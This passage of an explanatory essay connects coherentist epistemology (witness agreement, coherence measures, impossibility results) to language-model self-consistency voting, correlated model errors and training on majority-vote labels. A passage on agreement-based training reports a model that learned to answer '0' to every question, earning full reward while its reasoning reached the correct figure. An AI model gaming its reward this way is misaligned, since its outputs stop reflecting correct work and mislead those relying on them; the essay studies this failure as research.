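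Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour's examples are "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which a person acquires without inference, such as the belief that there is a cup on the table. His Observation Requirement says that a system of beliefs must treat a reasonable variety of these as highly reliable. A novelist can keep a plot coherent by controlling everything that goes into it, but a system that meets this requirement has to take in observations that weren't chosen to fit. BonJour argued that if such a system stays coherent and stable over a long period, its beliefs are probably true.

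The factory could give a similar role to what technicians saw, such as a hot bearing, and not to the model's diagnoses. But if observations have some credibility before anyone checks how they fit together, coherence isn't the only source of justification. The encyclopedia classes this view as weak foundationalism. To avoid it, a coherentist has to show that beliefs with no credibility of their own can gain some by agreeing.

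### Lewis against BonJour

Lewis discussed this problem using witnesses who are not very reliable but independently tell the same story. Although each report may add little to the story's probability, together they can make it highly probable, because false witnesses could have told any of a great many stories and would be unlikely to agree. Lewis insisted that each report must have some initial credibility. BonJour answered that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", since enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation.

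Both required the witnesses to be independent, and Olsson argues that this should mean conditional independence: once we fix whether the story is true, one report tells us nothing further about the other. If *A* is the story, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are two reports of it, the condition is

P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) = P(*E*₂ | *A*) and P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, not-*A*) = P(*E*₂ | not-*A*)

Conditionally independent reports can still be related. If one fairly honest witness names Smith, he is more likely to be guilty, so we should expect the next witness to name him too. Conditional independence only rules out other connections, such as the witnesses talking to each other.

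Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right about two conditionally independent witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who make different claims. The proof for one shared claim is short. If a report leaves the probability of *A* unchanged, a witness is equally likely to make it whether *A* is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of conditionally independent reports multiply, and 1 × 1 is still 1, so any number of such reports together also leave the probability of *A* unchanged.

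### Ten suspects

In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche discusses a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 1/2. If he is innocent, the probability is 1/2 × 1/9, or 1/18. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, so one report naming Smith raises the odds of his guilt from 1:9 to 1:1.

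| Reports naming Smith | Probability that Smith did it |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 50% |
| Two, conditionally independent | 90% |
| Three, conditionally independent | 99% |
| One, plus a copy of it | 50% |
| Any number, from witnesses who pick at random | 10% |

A witness who copies another would have named Smith whether or not Smith was guilty, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even if there is only a 50% chance that the second witness copied the first, the second report raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 50% to only 59%, instead of 90%.

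The example also helps to explain why BonJour's view can seem right. Roche imagines witnesses who, for all we know, are as likely to be liars as truth-tellers. They seem to have no credibility, yet enough agreement among them would convince most people. But if a truth-teller always names the culprit and a liar always names someone else, these are the witnesses in the table, and a single report already makes the named suspect five times as likely to be guilty. With ten suspects, a report is worthless only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

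Roche suggests that BonJour may have meant something weaker by "no credibility", namely that a report is no more likely to be true than false. On that reading BonJour is right. If each witness names the culprit only 20% of the time, one report naming Smith gives him a 20% chance of being guilty, but five independent reports naming him give 86%. BonJour also thought that agreement among known habitual liars would establish their story, but the calculation doesn't support this. If the witnesses name the culprit only 5% of the time, two reports naming Smith lower the probability that he is guilty from 10% to about 2%.

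### Huemer's reply

Huemer later decided that his proof didn't refute coherentism, because coherentists could reject its assumptions. In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (Huemer, 2007), he derived a condition under which two sources that lack individual credibility can still make a claim more probable by agreeing.

A variation on the ten suspects shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both witnesses are honest and a 90% chance that both are lying, and that each liar names an innocent suspect at random. One report naming Smith is worthless as evidence, because its probability is 10% whether or not he is guilty. The probability that both name him is 10% if he is guilty and 90% × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.1%, if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is 9, so two reports that are worthless individually together raise the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%. The proof doesn't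 apply here because the reports aren't conditionally independent. If Smith is guilty, one witness naming him shows that both are honest, so the other will name him too.

But this works only if liars choose whom to name independently. If they had conspired to blame an innocent person, each report would look the same, but their agreement would be worthless as evidence. The detective therefore needs to know something about how witnesses come to give false reports, and can't learn that from their agreement alone.

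Huemer defends his view further in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, which summarises his 2011 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replaced both assumptions of the proof. He replaced conditional independence with the requirement that, given the first report, the second is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The proof also assumed that a single report has no effect, but he requires this only when the other witness fails to back it up.

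Under these conditions, as the encyclopedia states them, agreement must raise the claim's probability, although the encyclopedia says that nobody has shown this. By the first condition, the claim is more probable given both reports than given the first alone, so learning that there is no second report must make it less probable than the first report alone did. By the second condition, that lower probability is the original one, so agreement raises the probability above it. The argument is short because the first condition assumes that the second report counts in the claim's favour, and someone without an answer key still has to find out whether it does.

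Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, found another exception, which applies when testimonies agree on incidental details. If two witnesses both name Smith and mention that he was carrying a birdcage, their agreement is much less likely to be a coincidence.

### Measuring coherence

Lewis's definition doesn't allow for degrees of coherence, and it accepts some absurd sets of claims. In an example Olsson uses, all students in a town like parties and nobody else does, while all people in their eighties watch birds and nobody else does. Very few people in their eighties are students. A report describes a suspect as a student who likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each claim is more probable given the other three, because one of them guarantees it, but the two halves of the description hardly fit together.

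Olsson discusses two measures that do allow for degrees. The overlap measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is:

overlap = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A* or *B*)

The other, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999, compares the probability that all the claims are true with what it would be if they had nothing to do with each other:

Shogenji's measure = P(*A* and *B*) / (P(*A*) × P(*B*))

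A value of 1 means that two claims are unrelated, and higher values mean that they support each other. With ten equally likely suspects, the measures give these results:

| What the witnesses say | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|
| "Smith or Jones" and "Smith or Brown" | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Both say "Smith, Jones or Brown" | 1 | 3.3 |
| Both say "Smith" | 1 | 10 |
| Three say "Smith" | 1 | 100 |

Overlap measures how much the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's measure comes closer to measuring how striking their agreement is. Philosophers have proposed many other measures and haven't settled on one.

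### Why no measure tracks truth

A useful measure of coherence would be truth-conducive, meaning that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true as a whole, other things being equal. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence can't have this property. Suppose one source says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety can't fly. If a third source adds that Tweety is a penguin, the story becomes more coherent, but all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone.

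Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence. They argued that we should compare the probability of the three claims given all three reports with the probability of the two claims given two reports, and that the larger set is sometimes more probable. Two results show that, even on this fairer comparison, no measure based on the probabilities of the claims is truth-conducive in general.

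Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, assume that the sources are conditionally independent, equally reliable and neither perfect nor worthless. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of each report, and let *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the probabilities, before any reports, that none, one or both of two claims are false. After both reports, the probability that both claims are true is

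*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁/*L* + *a*₂/*L*²)

They compare two pairs of claims:

| | Both true | One false | Both false | Both true, after reports with *L* = 10 | Both true, after reports with *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 74% | 35% |
| Pair 2 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% | 29% |

Good sources almost rule out the possibility that both claims are false, which was the main reason to doubt Pair 2, so Pair 2 ends up more probable than Pair 1. If the sources are poor, that possibility remains and Pair 1 is more probable. A coherence measure doesn't take the quality of the sources into account, so whichever pair it ranks higher, its ranking is wrong for some sources.

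The pairs were not equally probable at the start, so Bovens and Hartmann also give two sets of three claims that each start with a 5% chance of being entirely true. The order still reverses, with the first set more probable when the sources are good (65% against 61%) and less probable when they are poor (15% against 17%). They conclude that four plausible principles can't all hold: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, it applies to sets of any size, any two sets can be ranked by it, and a more coherent set is more likely to be true if all else is equal. They would give up the third, since for some pairs of sets there may be no answer to which is more coherent.

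Olsson's own result concerns two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. He holds fixed the initial probability that they are reliable and varies how probable their story was beforehand. Suppose each witness either knows who committed the crime or picks a name at random from all the suspects, and both name Smith.

| Chance that each witness knows | Smith did it, 2 suspects | Smith did it, 10 suspects |
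|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93% |
| 10% | 60% | 33% |

Shogenji's measure is 2 with two suspects and 10 with ten, so it ranks the cases correctly in the top row and wrongly in the bottom row. A measure that ranked them the other way would fail in the top row. The overlap measure avoids this problem because it is 1 in both cases, but it fails elsewhere. In Olsson's example, one group has two witnesses, who both say that a die landed on one. The other has 100 witnesses, of whom 99 say "one" and the last says "one or two". The overlap is lower in the larger group, although that group's story is much better supported.

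Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, reply that coherentists can avoid these results in several ways. One is to hold more things equal when comparing two sets, and Schupbach (2007) showed that some intuitively plausible choices of what to hold equal avoid Bovens and Hartmann's proof. The danger, according to the encyclopedia, is that coherence becomes truth-conducive by definition if we hold enough fixed.

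Coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one for most established measures of coherence. But someone who knows how reliable and independent the sources are can calculate the probability directly and doesn't need a coherence measure. The factory doesn't know this about its model, so it can't turn a coherence score into a probability that the diagnoses are true.

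### Voting over one model's samples

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples many answers and returns the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which choosing the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems.

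The *Guide* explains that voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. If 30% of its answers are right and the other 70% are scattered over many wrong ones, the right answer wins. This is Lewis's argument about false witnesses. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and more samples only make this more certain. The *Guide* states that accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, but this is true only for questions where the model's most common answer is right.

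Samples from one model are conditionally dependent. Even if we know the true cause of fault 17, seeing one sample helps us predict the next, because it is evidence of how the model tends to answer that report. Suppose one answer of "misaligned shaft" has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the initial odds are 1:4. If the factory treated ten identical answers as independent, it would calculate odds of about 262,000 to 1. If the model would always give the same answer to this report, the other nine answers add no evidence, and the odds are even.

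Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models at least 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions and compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

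Both can be true because accuracy on a single question is the model's chance of getting it right, and the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. Suppose that on six of ten questions, the model's most common answer is wrong and it gives the right one 15% of the time. On the other four, it is right half the time and its errors are spread across different answers.

| Questions | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of a large vote |
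|---|---|---|
| Six with a favourite wrong answer | 15% | about 0% |
| Four with scattered errors | 50% | about 100% |
| All ten | 29% | about 40% |

Voting lowers accuracy on six questions out of ten but raises average accuracy by 11 points. A question that the model gets right 15% of the time can lose only 15 points, while one that it gets right half the time can gain 50. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

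A factory that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible should therefore still vote, even with results like these. But it can't treat a clear majority as proof. When at least 75% of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions and Llama's on only 28.6%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Llama was close to guessing throughout, so the figure for Qwen is more informative. Bahuguna also tried accepting the majority answer from the first eight samples when at least 75% of them agreed, and taking the full vote otherwise. This saved samples but didn't improve accuracy.

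*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines what happens when a model replaces the majority answer after further checks. It counts rescues, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, separately from regressions, which replace a right answer with a wrong one. The study found that methods with similar gains in average accuracy can differ in how many regressions they cause.

### Larger models

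More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they tend to repeat the ones they make. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They varied each question, for example by rewording it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, instead of sampling the same prompt repeatedly. They then scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

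| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Accepting only the consistent answers would still reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 93% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones were consistent, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Inconsistency was stronger evidence of error, because it was more than five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. A factory could inspect the inconsistent diagnoses first.

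Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of questions. Qwen3 can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, so he could compare the two modes within the same model. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. On one set of maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

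That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the main set of maths problems, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning. He also tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers that seemed confident, across eight models and five sets of questions, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

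### Asking different models

A factory that asks models from different companies may not get independent answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, while picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

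Some of these matching errors probably come from the questions, since models with nothing else in common may pick the same tempting wrong option. Whether errors coincide for this reason or because the models share training data, a second model's vote adds less evidence than an independent one would.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. So two models from different companies may both be wrong even when each gives the same answer every time.

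Larger panels have this problem too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study attributes this gap to shared errors, although giving weak models as much weight as strong ones also makes a vote less accurate. Identifying the best model required an answer key, so a factory without one couldn't have known to use that model.

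The study also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of questions with four options.

A second or third model may add little to a forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. If three forecasters have unbiased errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by 67% when the errors are unrelated, by 53% at a correlation of 0.2, and by only 15% at 0.77. Some of the correlation comes from the events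 themselves, since two forecasters who both say 50% will always make the same error. Part of the gap between models and people could therefore come from differences in the questions.

Even models with nothing in common wouldn't provide independent evidence about report 17, because they would all read the same ambiguous line. If half of the faults that lead to such a line come from misaligned shafts and half from a lack of grease, a hundred models that all answer "misaligned shaft" will still be right only half the time. Adding a vibration measurement that the technician left out could help more than adding models. With the likelihood ratio of 4 from the earlier example, strong vibration would raise the probability of misalignment from 50% to 80%, provided that, given the cause, the measurement is independent of what the technician wrote.

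## Systems that learn from their own agreement

A vote over a model's samples does not change the model. Developers can also train the model on the winning answers, which then serve as self-generated labels. The factory could do this with its 100 fault reports, without an oracle. But the model would also learn from any mistake that won a vote, and the mistake could become self-reinforcing, meaning that training on it makes it more frequent.

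### Rewarding the majority answer

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Take a batch of questions and have the model answer each one several times (16 times in their experiments).
2. Find the most frequent final answer to each question.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response that ends in that answer, and 0 to the others.
4. Subtract the question's average reward from each response's reward.
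5. Adjust the model's parameters so that responses with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less probable.
6. Repeat with fresh answers from the updated model.

Training with gold labels works the same way, except that in step 2 the answer comes from an answer key.

Suppose the factory's model reads report 17 fifteen times and answers "misaligned shaft" nine times and "lack of grease" six times. The average reward is 9/15, or 0.6, so each "shaft" response gets +0.4 and each "grease" response gets −0.6, and the model becomes more likely to blame the shaft. If the true cause was a lack of grease, a gold label would have given each "grease" response +0.6 and each "shaft" response −0.4. With only two possible answers, a wrong vote pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction from a gold label.

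The model's existing preference decides which answer usually wins:

| Chance of "misaligned shaft" in one response | Chance that it wins a vote of 15 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 99.6% |

A slight preference for one answer tends to grow whether or not that answer is the true cause of the fault, and the more it grows, the less likely a later vote is to reverse it. Once all 15 responses agree, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing more from that question.

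Training a model on majority votes among its own answers sometimes makes it more accurate than the original votes. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment with a method called TTRL, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way. The accuracy of a 64-answer vote on a set of maths problems rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and after training even single answers were right more often than the original vote. What the model learned from some questions must have helped it with others, because if each question affected only the model's answers to that question, training could do little more than make every answer match the original majority.

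### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between answers to different questions. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together and then trains the model on them. In most of the paper's tasks, each item is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a maths problem, labelled "true" or "false".

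The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each item, the method shows a pretrained model all the other items with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to this item's label. It then adds up the logarithms:

*P*(*D*) = Σᵢ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labelled items)

Here *xᵢ* is an item, *yᵢ* is its label and *D* is the whole labelled set. If the model gives each of four labels a 90% probability based on the other three, the score is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If it can only guess, giving each label 50%, the score is −2.77. Labels score well when they follow a single pattern that the model recognises. This is a form of mutual support, but it is measured with the model's own probabilities.

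The simplest pattern is to give every item the same label. To prevent this, the method adds consistency constraints. Two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A. The full score is

*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

where *I* counts contradictions and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with *α* = 50. As they write the formula, it counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction costs two points, no more than lowering the probability of one label from 90% to 86.5%. This may be why many contradictions survived when only the score discouraged them, and why the search also repairs them directly.

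The search starts with about eight randomly labeled items. At each step it picks an item and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labeled items. If this creates a contradiction between two items, the search tries every consistent pair of labels for them and keeps the pair with the best score, so a new label can overturn an old one. The search then accepts the change if it raises the total score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by *d* with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* gradually decreases. With the published settings, a drop of five points has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and less than 1% after 10,000 steps. This lets the search recover from early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

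Wen and colleagues compared Llama models trained on labels from different sources:

| Task | Answer key or people | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% (key) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true, or a misconception? | 92.0% (key) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (people) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (key) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

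In the third row, each training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM's advantage there means that it predicted a group's preferences better than training on individual opinions did. In the last row, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so a system limited to their labels would have left much of the model's ability unused.

They also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with ICM's labels and one with human labels. The two scored about the same on average. The ICM version did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and coding. But the scores came from another of Anthropic's models, which may share some of the assistants' preferences.

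ICM can bring out a concept that the model already has, but it can't discover which concept the user has in mind. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. The consistency constraints mattered more for some tasks than others. Without them, the search almost always gave every item the same label when comparing responses, but rarely did so when judging misconceptions.

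### A preference for compressible answers

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives them. The model calculates this probability by predicting each answer from those before it. A more probable set takes fewer bits to describe (three bits for a probability of 1/8), so the most coherent set is also the one the model can compress the most. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones.

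Their example concerns the sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. There is a 30% chance of mayonnaise on both. The other 70% is split evenly between four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. "Mayonnaise on both" takes 1.7 bits to describe and each of the others takes 2.5, so it is the most coherent answer. But for either food alone, mayonnaise has only a 30% chance of being right, while mustard on the burger or ketchup on the fries has 35%. Answering "mayonnaise" twice gives 0.6 right answers on average, against 0.7 for "mustard" and "ketchup". So even if the model's probabilities are perfect, the most coherent set of answers is the most likely to be entirely right, but it may not have the most right answers on average.

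The paper's main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns a system that learns from some gold labels and is penalized for answers that take many bits to describe. The number of bits depends on a prior, a probability distribution over complete sets of answers. The theorem gives a minimum accuracy that the system will reach with probability at least 1 − *δ*. This minimum is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that the true answers come from. The distance between the two is the average number of extra bits needed to describe the true answers using the prior instead of the true distribution.

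To apply this to language models, Qiu and colleagues assume that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available, because it has learned from the largest sample of data. The theorem doesn't prove that assumption. It could easily be false for a narrow subject, for example if most of what the model read about hot bearings came from manuals that give misalignment as the cause.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes the worst outcomes, not typical ones, because it requires *δ* to be very small, and that the prior it identifies has the best guarantee but may not have the best accuracy. Any number below a valid minimum is also a valid minimum, so the guarantee matters only if it is close to the accuracy actually achieved. They did not test their penalty against alternatives. The theorem also needs gold labels. They conjecture that under certain conditions, maximising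 coherence without new labels gives the same result, because the pretrained model already reflects its training data, but they offer only an informal argument.

A companion result shows how weak such a guarantee can be. Suppose a model is undecided between two causes for each of 100 faults, so that the true causes take 100 bits to describe. Even with 100 gold labels, the formula's lower bound on accuracy, at 95% confidence, is below zero.

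The obvious objection, long made against coherentism, is that a false story can be perfectly coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model knows so much about the world that most false stories would conflict with its knowledge and score badly. They leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth. The reply seems good for falsehoods that conflict with many well-known facts, such as conspiracy theories, but it is much weaker for report 17, because nothing the model knows about the world conflicts with either a misaligned shaft or a lack of grease.

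The researchers also ran a small experiment. A model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but nobody could have identified those rounds without an answer key. In early trials, the model sometimes settled on answers that fitted together well but were often wrong. To reduce this, they drew half of the new answers from the model in its original state.

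### When agreement replaces accuracy

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn a full majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on majority votes, and it improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, its final answer was 0 whatever the question. In one of the two examples they publish, the model had to work out how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. Its reasoning reached the correct figure of 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward.

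A Llama model trained on maths problems got worse while its reward rose. Only the models with extra mathematical pretraining improved with majority votes. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding a model's confidence instead of agreement among its answers, and performance collapsed in every setting.

Less dramatic failures are harder to notice. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a mathematics competition, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. The share of responses that matched the most common answer rose much faster with majority votes than with gold labels, reaching its limit at around step 125. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time, well below the level reached with gold labels. Across three sets of problems, majority votes raised average accuracy from 33.2% to 51.6%, while gold labels raised it to 78.7%.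 This gap overstates the advantage of gold labels on new problems, because the models were tested on the problems they had trained on, and training with gold labels had already rewarded the correct answers.

However, rising agreement doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained a model with gold labels for 26 steps and found that the average share of responses that gave the most common answer rose from 38% to 55%. That answer was right about as often at the end (37% of questions) as at the start (34%). A factory that saw its model's answers converge like this couldn't tell whether the model was improving or collapsing.

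### Why wrong votes can do little harm

The strongest evidence in favour of majority-vote training also comes from Wilson and colleagues. They argue that considering one question at a time, as in the example of report 17, is misleading. The model uses the same parameters to answer every question, and each training step sums the parameter changes from hundreds of questions. In typical batches, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own contribution. A wrong label on one question therefore matters little unless wrong labels on other questions shift the model's answer in the same direction.

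They tested this by calculating how majority votes and gold labels would each change the model, given the same set of responses. Each change is a direction in a space with one dimension for every parameter. They compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Gold-label updates from different questions differ from each other, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84 depending on the model. Majority-vote updates were about as close to gold-label updates as gold-label updates were to each other. After correcting for the random choice of questions, the estimated cosine between majority-vote and gold-label updates was between 0.99 and 1.02 on all five models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families. (Estimates can exceed 1 by chance.) In one batch, the majority was wrong on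 76 of the questions compared. The majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them, because of what the model learned from the rest of the batch.

This comparison left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because the model learns nothing from gold labels on those questions. Majority votes on them can still change the model. When the researchers included these questions for one model, the estimated cosine stayed close to 1 (0.985), but the part of the update that pointed away from the gold direction grew much larger in that batch.

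The researchers then introduced errors into the gold rewards by changing some 1s to 0s and some 0s to 1s. In one version they chose the responses at random, and in the other they marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right. The table gives the estimated cosine with the gold update.

| Share of rewards changed | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
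| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors didn't change the update's direction, although the estimate at 30% errors was too noisy for a confidence interval. But if 30% of rewards are wrong at random, the expected update is only 40% as long, because the wrong 30% cancels another 30% that is right. When the same share of errors was chosen by answer length, the update turned slightly away from the gold direction, so the model would have learned to write short answers at the expense of correct ones.

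Wen and colleagues made a set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had its mistakes placed at random, and found that models did worse with it. This is probably because they gave the labels to the model as examples in a prompt, which has room for perhaps 160 of them and involves no training. Random mistakes have little chance to cancel out there, and they also obscure the pattern the examples are meant to show.

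### Unrelated errors and errors that share a direction

Proposition 2 of Wilson and colleagues explains why the two kinds of error differ so much. Suppose a batch has *B* questions, and the majority is wrong on a share *ε* of them. Each wrong label adds an error to the update. Let *R* be the length of the combined errors at right angles to the gold update, divided by the length of the gold update. If *R* is 0, the update points in the gold direction, and a larger *R* turns it further away. The proposition states that

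*R*² = *ε* × (*sₑ*²/*s_g*²) × (1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρₑ*) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ_g*)

Here *sₑ* is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label, and *s_g* is the typical size of one question's contribution to the gold update. *ρₑ* measures how similar the errors are in direction from one question to the next, and *ρ_g* measures the same for the gold contributions. A value of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

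The formula depends on how arrows add up. If 100 arrows of equal length all point the same way, their sum is 100 times as long as one arrow, but if they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically only about ten times as long (the square root of 100). The gold contributions share a direction to a small extent, so in a large batch their total grows almost in proportion to the number of questions, while the total of unrelated errors grows much more slowly.

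For example, suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, *sₑ* equals *s_g*, and *ρ_g* is 0.01. The table compares unrelated errors (*ρₑ* = 0) with errors that share a direction (*ρₑ* = 0.04). These values are of the same order as those Wilson and colleagues measured for one model when they changed its rewards by length.

| Questions in the batch | *R*, unrelated errors | *R*, errors that share a direction |
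|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

With 16 questions, unrelated errors and errors that share a direction turn the update by about the same amount. With 10,000, unrelated errors turn it by only about 3 degrees, while errors that share a direction turn it by 31. No batch is large enough to bring the tangent of the second angle below about 0.6, which equals *ε* × √(*ρₑ*/*ρ_g*) when *sₑ* and *s_g* are the same. Lowering the error rate would reduce the turn in both cases, but in a large batch, 30% unrelated errors turn the update less than 5% errors that share a direction, for which the limit is 0.1.

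*R* accounts only for the part of the errors perpendicular to the gold update. Errors can also point directly against the gold update, which is how the length rule turned the update more than 90 degrees away from it.

Wilson and colleagues measured the errors from real majority votes on Qwen3-4B and found almost no shared direction. The average cosine between errors on different questions was below 0.001, about the same as for random rewards, compared with up to 0.028 for gold contributions. The model's mistakes on maths problems seem to have been specific to each problem.

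That may not hold for simpler questions. The problems had many possible answers, but report 17 has only two, so a wrong vote exactly reverses what a gold label would teach. If the gold labels would all push the update in one direction, the wrong votes would all push it in the opposite direction. In the simplest case, with 30% of votes wrong, the update would point the same way as with gold labels but be 40% as long, and with 60% wrong it would point the opposite way.

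Even on maths problems, majority votes worked less well than gold labels over a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on separate test problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training, and to 84.5% with gold labels. Doubling the batch size in a shorter run didn't close the gap, so errors that cancel within a batch can't fully explain it. Errors from nine successive steps also pointed slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would, which could matter more over a longer run.

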